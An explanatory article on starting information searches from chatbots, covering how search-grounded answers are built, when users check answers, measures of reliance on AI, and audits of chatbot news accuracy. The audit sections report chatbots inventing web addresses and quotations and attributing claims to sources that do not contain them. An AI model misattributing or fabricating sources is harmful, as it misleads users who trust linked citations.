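# Chatbots as a starting point for finding information, and whether users keep control of the result

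## What it means to start from a chatbot's answer and keep control of it

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken questions in prose. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write new text. People increasingly ask chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine. Search engines have also started to provide AI-written answers, and Google now places a summary called an AI Overview at the top of some results pages.

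A search engine returns documents and leaves the reader to work out an answer, while a chatbot gives the answer directly. This saves work, but the work includes choices that affect whether the answer is right, such as which words to search for, which pages to believe, and what to make of pages that disagree. People who start with a chatbot may still make those choices, may check the answer afterwards instead, or may simply accept it. The evidence on this comes from surveys and interviews, which capture stated behaviour (what people report doing), and from logs, browsing data and observers, which capture recorded behaviour (what people do).

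### The same question by two routes

In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) asked 22 people four questions about medical treatments, including whether melatonin, a hormone sold as a sleep aid, helps against jet lag. Participants had web search and a chatbot side by side on the screen. The researchers took the correct answer, that melatonin does help, from a Cochrane review, a systematic synthesis of the clinical evidence.

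To use a search engine, the traveller first turns the question into search terms, perhaps "melatonin jet lag". The engine returns a list of entries, each with a title, a web address and a short extract. The traveller chooses which entries to open, reads and compares them, and puts the answer into words. Participants used their own judgement in these steps. One skipped a page because it dated from 2017, another preferred the publisher Springer to a competing source, and a third stopped searching once two sources agreed. The traveller still does not have full control, because the engine's ranking narrows the choice before they see anything. Results pages also showed direct answers above the links well before chatbots arrived, and MIT Technology Review (2022) traced AI-written answers back to that format.

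With a chatbot, the traveller types the whole question and gets a paragraph back. If the chatbot searched at all, it wrote the search terms, picked the pages, reconciled them and summarised the result. The traveller still words the question and decides whether to believe the paragraph and buy the tablets. Mayerhofer and colleagues noted participants paying attention to where information came from in 16 of the 26 tasks done by web search alone, and in none of the 17 done by chat alone. The study's design explains part of this difference, because its chatbot ran on the old model GPT-3.5 and showed no sources. Current chatbots usually attach links when they search, so a traveller today could look at the sources, but only at pages the chatbot has already picked.

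### How a chatbot makes an answer from the web

A search-grounded answer is one that the chatbot writes after retrieving web pages, usually with links to some of them. Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models describes a process that runs without the user's involvement once they submit a question.

A chatbot's answer begins with a decision about whether to search the web. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a question depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it draws on established facts or basic science. The melatonin question could fit either category. The choice also depends heavily on the model. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models, and the share that triggered a search ranged from 14% to 83%. Users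 can override the model's choice by turning search on themselves, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*.

Next the model writes the queries, which can differ a good deal from what the user typed. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system may send out several searches at once, including "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". ChatGPT can also use what it has stored about the user. In OpenAI's example, a person who once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for good vegan restaurants in that city. Similarly, if someone who had mentioned a pregnancy asked about melatonin, the model might search for melatonin in pregnancy. That could well be the better search, but the user would not have chosen it. The model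 may search again after reading the first results, and Amani and colleagues found that queries grew more specific from one round to the next.

A search service then returns pages, and each company's service tends to favour different sites. In chats that 613 users donated to Amani and colleagues, Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but neither site appeared in the results that Claude received. One chatbot might therefore give a traveller an answer based partly on other travellers' anecdotes while another does not, without the traveller having asked for either.

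The model selects from the pages it retrieves. Newer versions of Claude can write and run a small program to pick out the parts of the results that seem relevant, and only those parts are added to the text the model works from. The model then chooses which pages to link to. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), a test agent built on GPT-5.4 retrieved a median of 12 pages per question and cited about six.

The model then writes the answer, combining what it retrieved with what it learned in training. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and tried to trace each one. They traced many to cited pages and others to pages the model had retrieved but not cited, but could not trace some to anything it had retrieved. A reader who opened every link would therefore still not have seen everything the answer was based on.

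The links come last. In Google's sample answer about the 2024 European football championship, one link covers the sentence naming the winner and another covers the sentence about Spain's record number of titles. The software stores each link with the exact text it belongs to. Claude's citations also include up to 150 characters of the cited page. A link shows that the system paired a sentence with a page. It doesn't guarantee citation support, which means that the page says what the answer attributes to it, and OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and check.

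An answer written from training alone skips nearly all of this. The model writes from learned patterns, so there is no query to inspect and there are no retrieved pages to go back to. Its training data ends at a fixed date, so the answer can't draw on anything newer. The model generates any web address in the answer along with the rest of the text. To check the answer, the traveller has to start a search from scratch or tell the chatbot to run one.

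### Editorial control and its four decisions

Here, editorial control means that the user decides what to ask, which sources count, which claims to accept, and what to conclude or pass on. Each of these decisions leaves traces that an observer could look for.

| Decision | Signs that the user kept it | Signs that the user lost it |
|---|---|---|
| What to ask | Rewords or narrows the question after reading; notices when the answer misses the point | Accepts an answer to a different question; follows the chatbot's suggested next steps unaltered |
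| Which sources count | Opens, rejects or replaces sources, or tells the chatbot which kinds to use | Takes the cited pages as given, or never considers where the answer came from |
| Which claims to accept | Tests the claims that matter and drops or corrects a false one | Accepts a false claim that an available check would have exposed |
| What to conclude or pass on | Can give reasons for the conclusion, and departs from the answer where evidence or circumstances call for it | Repeats the answer's conclusion or wording even where it is wrong or does not fit |

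A user can delegate work to a chatbot and still make the decisions. For example, a traveller who asks about melatonin and tells the chatbot to use only systematic reviews has delegated the search but decided which sources count. It is harder to tell whether a user kept control when they agree with the chatbot, because someone who looked into melatonin and came to agree reaches the same conclusion as someone who copied the answer. To tell the two apart, researchers need either a record of the steps the user took or a chatbot answer the researchers know is wrong, which a user in control has some chance of catching.

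The way a user words a question can affect the answer, even when the chatbot does everything after that. ALIA's *Chatbots as a Source of Information?*, a guide from Luxembourg's media regulator, describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The test was about a fabricated video which claimed that up to 450 Ukrainians a month were dying while trying to cross the river Tisza. Claude rejected the claim when NewsGuard asked about it neutrally. But when NewsGuard treated the deaths as fact and asked only which river it was, Claude attributed the claim to Human Rights Watch and cited sites from a Russian disinformation network.

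Regulators also use "editorial control" to describe the influence companies have over the chatbots they build. ALIA attributes "a form of editorial control" to these companies because they choose the training data, the sources a chatbot can reach, its standing instructions and how it ranks what it finds. These choices limit what users can choose from. For example, a user can't weigh a Reddit thread that the search service never returned. But users might still accept every word from a carefully run chatbot, or check the output of a carelessly run one. From here on, "editorial control" means control by users unless stated otherwise.

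### Shah and Bender's objection

The worry that AI-written answers would take these decisions away predates ChatGPT. In 2021 Google researchers proposed replacing the ranked list with a language model that would answer like an expert, and the company showed early systems of this kind. Shah and Bender (2022) replied in *Situating Search* that people do more than look up known facts when they search. They also scan a field to see what it contains, compare options before they know their own criteria, or discover that they have asked the wrong question.

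Shah and Bender give the example of a tenant who asks who can help prevent an eviction. The relevant pages come from government offices, charities and predatory firms. On a results page, the tenant can see that range and begin to sort through it. A chatbot's single answer may combine any of those pages and hide their differences. Shah and Bender add that a direct answer sounds final, which discourages further searching, and that it may be false.

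Another, real example involves a 24-hour nurse line, where the right number depends on the caller's insurance. According to the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), a friend of Bender's waited on hold for a long time to reach a nurse who could not help because the friend was on the wrong medical plan. Links to the various plans would have shown the difference at once.

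The technical half of the argument has not held up well. Shah and Bender thought a dialogue system would need "science-fiction level advances" to stand in for a librarian who asks about the caller's insurance, and chatbots now routinely ask follow-up questions. Emily Bender (2024), in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, still held that a language model is right only by chance. But Amani and colleagues found that all four models scored higher for factual accuracy, as graded by other models, on answers they chose to write without searching than on answers they searched for. If the models were right only by chance, their accuracy would not differ in this way.

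Bender also argued that even a chatbot that was always right would deprive people of practice in judging sources. She answered the suggestion that retrieval and links solve the problem by arguing that readers cannot easily notice what a summary leaves out, and that having a summary discourages them from opening the pages it links to. Researchers can test the last prediction with records of clicks.

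### Trust, reliance and checking

Verification, or checking, means any act that tests a chatbot's claim, such as opening a cited page, searching elsewhere, asking a person, or asking the chatbot for its evidence. Asking the chatbot can work, though it may look circular. One participant in the health study by Mayerhofer and colleagues reached the correct answer by asking the chatbot which studies supported its claim about antioxidants and fertility.

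Trust is the belief that an answer is probably right, while reliance is acting on it. The traveller relies on the answer by packing the melatonin, whatever he or she thinks of chatbots. Someone who accepts a wrong answer overrelies, and someone who rejects a right one underrelies. Reliance is calibrated when the user accepts the right answers and catches the wrong ones. This takes more than an accurate opinion of the chatbot in general. If it is right 95 times in 100, a user who accepts every answer has good reason to trust it but still overrelies five times.

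In March 2023, Capra and Arguello watched ten students research osmosis, stock-market metrics and income inequality for *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, one of the first studies of chat within search. The students had Bing results beside a GPT-3.5 chatbot and 20 minutes for each task. One student said they did not trust the chatbot, but still relied on it when time ran short on the stock task, pasting several of its answers straight into their notes.

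The students fell roughly into three groups. Some ignored the chatbot. Some asked it a specific question during an ordinary search, such as what limitations a certain metric had. Others started with it to get an overview and a list of terms, which they then looked up on the web. One student in this last group asked it to list the best metrics and then researched each one separately, so the chatbot determined which metrics the student looked into, but the student kept some control over which claims to accept. Many complained that the chatbot gave no sources. Several found it easiest to believe when it matched what they already knew, yet some found it most useful on subjects they knew little about, where they had the least knowledge to check it against.

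Capra and Arguello called the work exploratory. One of them analysed the sessions in under a week, and ten students from one campus cannot show how common any of these habits were. In the interviews, several students supposed that the chatbot was summarising the search results next to it. This misunderstanding matters for checking, because the chatbot had no access to those results and wrote its answers from its training alone.

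## When checking is worth the effort, and how reliance is measured

Checking takes time, and nobody can check everything a chatbot tells them, so users have to choose. In principle, a check is worth making when

q × s × L > c

where q is the chance that the answer is wrong, s is the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one, L is the loss the user avoids by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as minutes.

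Suppose a cook asks a chatbot how much baking powder goes into a sponge cake. If 5% of such answers are wrong, checking two recipe sites catches 80% of the errors, and a ruined cake wastes an hour, then checking prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. A check that takes three minutes is therefore not worth the time.

Now suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a small child. The chatbot is more reliable here and errs only 2% of the time, the leaflet in the box would reveal the error 90% of the time, and the parent would give up at least 100 hours (6,000 minutes) to avoid a wrong dose. Reading the leaflet takes three minutes and is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 6,000 = 108 minutes. The parent could reasonably skip it only if the error rate were below about 1 in 1,800, compared with about 1 in 16 for the cake.

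Small changes in the other terms can reverse the decision. If the chatbot links to a recipe that the cook can read in 30 seconds, checking the answer about the cake becomes worth the effort. The type of check matters too. Asking "Are you sure?" takes seconds, but Biswas and Lin (2026) point out in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that it sends the user back to the system that made the claim.

Even experts can have a low s. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, someone reviewing 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, would catch four or five errors and raise nine false alarms. The simple rule doesn't account for false alarms.

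In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model people at work with a fuller version of the rule, which accounts for what happens after a worker finds an error. The worker has to redo the task, which takes effort and may go wrong again, so people who couldn't have done the task well themselves gain less from checking. Users can also discard a doubtful answer without checking it. *PA-User* (2026) simulates people who read AI-generated content and choose whether to accept, verify or discard it according to their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left.

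### Three theories of who checks and when

The rule describes what a user with good estimates would do. Three older theories of how people tend to behave disagree about when people fail to check properly.

Information foraging theory compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) models how people divide their time between clusters of information, which items they pursue, and how they guess an item's value from nearby cues such as a link's text ("information scent"). On this theory, people should open a source when it looks worth the time. They should expect to gain little from a click when the answer already seems complete, and they should click a link that names a well-known medical body more often than an unlabelled icon. Checking should therefore depend heavily on how the links look, whether or not the answer is wrong.

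Epistemic vigilance is the capacity to guard against being misinformed by others. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) compares it to walking through a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also lightly monitor everyone's path and pay closer attention when someone looks careless or aggressive. Because vigilance takes effort, people apply little of it to claims that don't matter to them.

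Sperber and colleagues use this to reinterpret an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. Participants read invented facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each was true or false. Participants who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, which Gilbert took as evidence that people by default believe what they read. But it made no difference to the participants if a Monishna was not a star. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically.

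On this account, people should check answers that matter to them or that clash with what they already know. They may still miss a chatbot's errors. Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance mainly protects against dishonesty, because other people are honestly mistaken no more often than we are. Users have no obvious reason to suspect a chatbot of misleading them about baking powder, and its wrong answers may read as fluently as its right ones.

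Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, and complacency is the related failure to monitor a machine that usually works. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes for their attention. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a summary for hospital staff, adds that people question automation less once they perceive it as reliable at least 70% of the time, and that people who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. Busy users who have had good results in the past are therefore likely to check least, even when a mistake would be serious.

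The theories differ most clearly when a tired parent, after weeks of good answers from a chatbot, asks it about a dose. Epistemic vigilance predicts that the parent will check the answer because it matters, while automation bias predicts that they won't. Information foraging predicts that they will check if a promising source is easy to reach.

People's own explanations fit all three. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans. Some said they checked when a topic was important or a result looked absurd, while others said checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study, a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check based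 on the likely consequences of an error, which is close to weighing L.

### Why better accuracy can reduce checking

When a chatbot becomes more accurate, its error rate, q, falls and fewer checks are worth the time they take. Lijo (2026) works this out in *Counting the Bandages* for someone who checks AI drafts and can choose how long to spend on each. In Lijo's main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but ten hours are lost if it goes out unnoticed. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

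A worker who knows that 10% of drafts are wrong should check each one for about 12 minutes. If the error rate falls to 1%, the worker should check for less than a minute. In both cases about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the worker stops when the chance of a remaining mistake no longer justifies another minute of checking. The better AI saves time without making the finished work more accurate. Quality starts to improve only when the error rate falls below 0.85% and the worker stops checking. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors; under other assumptions, the share of drafts that go out with an error rises or falls.

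The remaining errors can also become harder to spot. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so s may fall along with q. Subtle errors are harder to catch too. Experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of planted ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. If developers fix the most obvious errors first, the remaining ones will be those users are least likely to catch.

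In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua formally modeled a similar trade-off, in which more accurate AI gives people less reason to make an effort. He then ran a field experiment with 181 recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, recruiters with lower-quality AI were less likely to automatically pick the candidate it recommended.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay employers would need to offer people to stay alert rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they also found that AI with predictable weaknesses is easier to oversee, because people know where to look. A private user has no employer to pay them to stay alert, and benefits less from each check as errors become rarer.

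Less checking doesn't usually leave users with more false beliefs. Someone who accepts every answer from a chatbot that errs 1% of the time accepts fewer errors than someone who catches half the errors of a chatbot that errs 10% of the time. One exception is an example from Huang and colleagues, in which a worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Handing over the task without checking lowers accuracy by ten points, but the worker may still prefer it because it saves effort and the employer bears much of the loss. With these figures, a worker who checks the AI's answers is more accurate than one working alone only if they catch more than about 38% of its errors. Total errors also depend on how much people use the chatbot. If the error rate halves but people ask three times as many questions, they receive 50% more errors.

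### Formulas for appropriate reliance

To find out whether people rely on the right answers, researchers usually ask them to decide, show them the AI's advice, and let them decide again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use this sequence to define two measures:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the user was wrong, the advice was right and the user adopted it ÷ all cases where the user was wrong and the advice was right

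Relative self-reliance = cases where the user was right, the advice was wrong and the user kept their answer ÷ all cases where the user was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions this way and disagrees with the chatbot on 40. The chatbot is right on 30 of those, and the user switches to its answer on 25, so relative AI reliance is 25/30, or 83%. The user is right on the other ten and keeps their answer on three, so relative self-reliance is 3/10, or 30%. Low self-reliance indicates overreliance, and low AI reliance indicates underreliance.

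Researchers need to measure both how often people adopt correct advice and how often they keep their own correct answers, because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples adopted correct advice more often than those who saw only which features had influenced the AI. But they kept their own correct answers less often than those who saw no explanation.

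Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the user and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. This makes sense for measuring changes of mind, but it misses users whose false beliefs the chatbot confirms. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also notes that people may look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion, and that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer to score against.

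The bigger problem with applying these formulas to chatbots is that people often ask because they have no answer. The parent has no dose in mind to keep or abandon, so neither formula applies. Researchers could ask the parent to guess first, but guessing may change how people use the advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who predicted before seeing the AI's advice relied on it at a rate closer to the ideal than those who saw it immediately. An experiment that asks for a first answer may therefore make people's reliance look closer to ideal than it is in ordinary use.

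The share of questions that the AI gets wrong can also be unrealistic. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 16 hotel reviews, which participants had to classify as genuine or fake. Their AI was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This gave them enough errors to measure self-reliance, but people may respond differently when errors are rare.

Guo and colleagues' own measure is how much worse people do than they could have done with the same information, and it separates two causes. In the example of 100 questions, suppose the user and the chatbot were both right on 55 of the 60 questions where they agreed. Following the chatbot every time would give 85 right answers, and choosing perfectly between the two would give 95. The user got 55 + 25 + 3 = 83, two fewer than by always following the chatbot.

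Excessive reliance explains little of the gap. The user followed the chatbot in 32 of the 40 disagreements, close to the ideal of 30. Following it 32 times in the best-chosen cases would have given 93 right answers. Two of the 12 lost points therefore come from relying too often (reliance loss, in Guo and colleagues' terms), and the other ten come from relying in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the gain available from choosing well, which is ten points here.

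Guo and colleagues found this pattern in data from an earlier experiment, in which participants answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help. The original researchers suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed this, but found that it did little harm compared with accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Telling users to trust AI less would do little to fix that larger problem, because they would need help to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. The measure can also give more weight to serious mistakes, such as a wrong dose of medicine, than to minor ones, such as a cake that doesn't rise. It still assumes that the user had an answer before seeing the AI's, but the distinction between how often people rely on AI and when they do is useful even if they had none.

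### One hundred answers, ten of them wrong

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers to questions on which the user had no prior opinion, and ten of the answers are wrong. Assume for simplicity that checking a wrong answer always reveals the error.

| What the user checks | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Checks per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | none made |
| 20 answers at random | about 2 | about 8 | about 10 |
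| The 20 most suspicious answers | 7 | 3 | about 3 |
| All 100 answers | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The rate of checking is a poor measure of editorial control by itself. Suppose two users each check 20 answers, but one chooses them at random and accepts eight errors, while the other accepts three. A survey or log that counted checks would show no difference between them. A third user who checked only five answers and caught three errors would still do better than the random checker, with a quarter as many checks. In their study of chat logs, Biswas and Lin similarly count requests for evidence and objections as "scrutiny" but not as successful verification.

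Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check what looks suspicious may miss errors that are hard to spot, like the three left over in the example. Those errors may also be the more serious ones. If the user corrected seven recipes but accepted a wrong dose, the count of seven corrections would not reflect how serious the missed error was.

Random checks are also better for learning how reliable the chatbot is. The random checker finds about two errors in 20 answers, which gives an estimate near the true error rate of 10%. The other user finds seven in 20 and would conclude that the chatbot is wrong about a third of the time, unless they allowed for how they chose the answers.

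### Is it reasonable to check only seldom?

There is a good case for checking rarely. Many questions are like the one about the cake, and some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they used AI mainly for entertainment or for nothing important enough to check. In Lijo's model, a worker who keeps checking after the error rate has fallen far enough is wasting time. A user who checks 2% of answers may have picked the 2% worth checking, so a low checking rate doesn't show that the user has lost control.

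This defence assumes that users have a fair idea of q and L, but there are reasons to doubt this. People tend to judge how hard a question is for AI by how hard a person would find it, but *Human Learning about AI* (2024) points out that what makes a task hard for people doesn't necessarily make it hard for AI. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly assumes that users may know how well a system does overall, but not how reliable it is on the question they are asking. Experience can mislead them too, because an unnoticed error looks like another good answer. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they trusted AI because it draws on the whole internet, which is an even weaker reason.

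Someone would have to check many answers to establish that checking is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, they would have to check 352 answers of the same kind and find no errors. Few people will do that for questions about medicines.

Users may misjudge L when the harm is delayed or falls on someone else. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked so as not to look stupid when other people read the work. Embarrassment is a real harm, but considering it alone leaves out the harm to a reader who acts on a mistake that nobody notices. Checking is also harder for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes places where mobile data is expensive, connections are unreliable and local reference works are scarce. Gaps in training data can also make chatbots less dependable in these places, so the people with the most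 reason to check may find it hardest.

Underestimating the error rate q also wastes more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, with a true error rate of 10%, a worker who believes it is 1% saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses about 33 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested the first case on an AI reviewer checking figures in company briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the truth. The experiment had no human participants, so it supports the model's logic more than any claim about how people behave.

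Checking only rarely therefore makes sense for the cake, but a short check of the dose is worth making even if the user's estimates are far off. Between these extremes, an occasional check can be useful even when it is unlikely to find an error. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, suggests that as errors become rarer, checking does less to catch mistakes and more to keep users' trust in line with how well the system works.

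## Audits of chatbot answers and their sources

A user deciding whether to check an answer needs some idea of how often answers are wrong and how often checking would reveal the error. Auditors estimate the error rate by grading large numbers of answers, and some also open the links. Their headline figures often combine four faults, and opening the link reveals some of them more reliably than others. The examples below come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, of chatbot answers about the news.

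| Fault | Example | What a reader finds at the link |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, which it neither bans nor permits | The truth, if the page is accurate and covers the point |
| Invented source | ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini gave plausible web addresses that did not exist | No page |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Perplexity attributed a description of Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian to a German news report that did not contain it | A page without the claim |
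| True but outdated or one-sided summary | Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006 | A page that agrees with the answer, so only its date or another source reveals the problem |

One answer can contain several faults. In May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was still pope. One of its links led to the Wikipedia page about Yle. A reader who opened it could have seen that the page was irrelevant, but would still have had to look elsewhere to find out who the pope was.

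### News answers in 2025

The BBC and EBU used 30 questions from audiences, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity these questions in May and June 2025. They graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious inaccuracies in 20%, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and a serious lack of context in 14%; some answers had more than one of these problems. The four chatbots were about equally accurate, with serious inaccuracies in 18% to 22% of each one's answers.

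Gemini accounts for much of the 31% sourcing figure. It had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three chatbots combined. 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% contained attributions, such as "according to Radio France", that the journalists found to be wrong or could not verify. The journalists may have encouraged this by beginning each question with a request to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Few ordinary users ask for that, so the 31% may not apply to their questions. The journalists were also judging how chatbots treated their employers' work, which they knew well but had a stake in.

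Some errors would be hard to notice without opening the source. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was quashed, but the BBC article it cited made clear that they reopened it during his appeal. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant errors in the quotation. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quotation and apparently invented two others, all with links to real BBC articles. Readers might well assume that a quotation with a link has already been checked.

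The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, which allows a comparison over six months. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with serious inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, although ChatGPT and Perplexity became no more accurate. The comparison is rough because the earlier test used paid versions of some chatbots and the later one used free versions.

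These models are now old, as ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash. The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the German broadcaster DW. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the 2025 results to press for regulation (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

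Chatbots used to refuse more questions, which was inconvenient but showed users that they needed to look elsewhere. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* collected 300 answers about the 2024 British election from GPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity, and Gemini often refused to answer. In the 2025 study, the four chatbots refused only 0.5% of questions. The BBC and EBU also cite NewsGuard tests in which refusals fell from 31% to zero in a year, while false answers became more common.

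### More recent audits

A larger audit from 2026, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, covers 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on politics, the economy, health and consumer questions. The company used AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. About 30% of answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Because the judges disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, the exact percentages deserve less weight than the large gaps between chatbots.

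The 30% is the share of answers with at least one error, and an answer may contain many claims. If each answer contained 20 claims and errors were independent, fewer than 2% of claims would have to be wrong for 30% of answers to contain an error. The risk is therefore much lower than 30% for someone who needs a single fact from a long answer, though someone who forwards the whole answer still has a 30% chance of passing on an error. Many of the errors were also small and precise, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a market date off by a day, so a reader would have little reason to suspect them.

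The quality of a chatbot's sources was a poor guide to its accuracy, so a user who looked only at the names of the sources would have trusted a less accurate chatbot. Claude had the best average score for source quality, but more than 40% of its answers contained errors. ChatGPT made the fewest errors, but 51% of its foreign policy answers cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state.

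Other testers focused on outdated and incomplete answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. Many were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive topics such as voter ID. But chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that Copilot also left out a needed qualification when it wrote that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if their flight is cancelled or delayed.

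Opening the link does little to help readers catch this kind of error. A reader in Scotland might find every word of an answer confirmed on an official page about English rules. To notice the problem, the reader would have to know that Scotland has its own rules, or check the page's date and scope.

### What chatbots retrieve and cite

Chatbot answers often have no link to open. In the chats that users donated to Amani and colleagues, the chatbots searched the web in only about 6% of exchanges. That share has been rising, and these were ordinary chats of every kind, many of which may not have needed a search. But prompts about health led to a search less often than prompts about travel, so a parent asking about a child's dose may be less likely to get a source than someone asking about hotels.

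Searching usually made answers more accurate. Amani and colleagues reran the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, this time with search turned off. GPT-5.3 scored 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy with search and 2.81 without it, and Grok and DeepSeek improved by similar or slightly smaller amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41). This small difference means little, because other models graded the answers and their scores fell within one point of human scores only 67% to 77% of the time.

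When chatbots did cite pages, only 1% to 2% of the addresses were made up. Invented sources are the easiest fault to catch, but these results suggest that catching them would solve only a small part of the problem.

Citation support was much less dependable. Amani and colleagues used a model to compare each claim with the linked pages, a method that agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time. The link directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the chatbot and setting. Other links in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages the chatbot retrieved but did not cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page.

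A claim may still be true even if its link doesn't support it. In the ChatGPT chats, claims supported by the adjacent link scored 3.47 for factual accuracy, claims supported only by uncited pages scored 3.33, and claims with no support anywhere scored 2.84. A user who opens the links can't distinguish the last two groups, because the cited pages support neither. Rejecting every claim that the links don't support would remove many of the weakest claims, but also many that are about as accurate as the supported ones. Opening links is therefore better for deciding which claims need another source than for deciding which are false.

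The links are also a small and changing selection of the pages a chatbot retrieves. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the searches and page retrievals behind ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions in English and Chinese, each asked 20 times. The fast version of GPT-5.5 retrieved about 23 main pages per answer and credited six or seven. A reasoning version of GPT-5.4, tested on fewer questions, ran almost 12 searches per answer and retrieved about 74 pages, but credited only about eight. Users therefore got hardly any more links when the chatbot did more research, and many more of the pages it retrieved were hidden from them.

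ChatGPT never searched for the user's exact words in the GPT-5.5 runs. When asked a question in Chinese, it searched only in English about 70% of the time. Searching in English may find better pages on some subjects, but it could also give Chinese readers sources that are harder to check and a selection that favours the English-speaking world.

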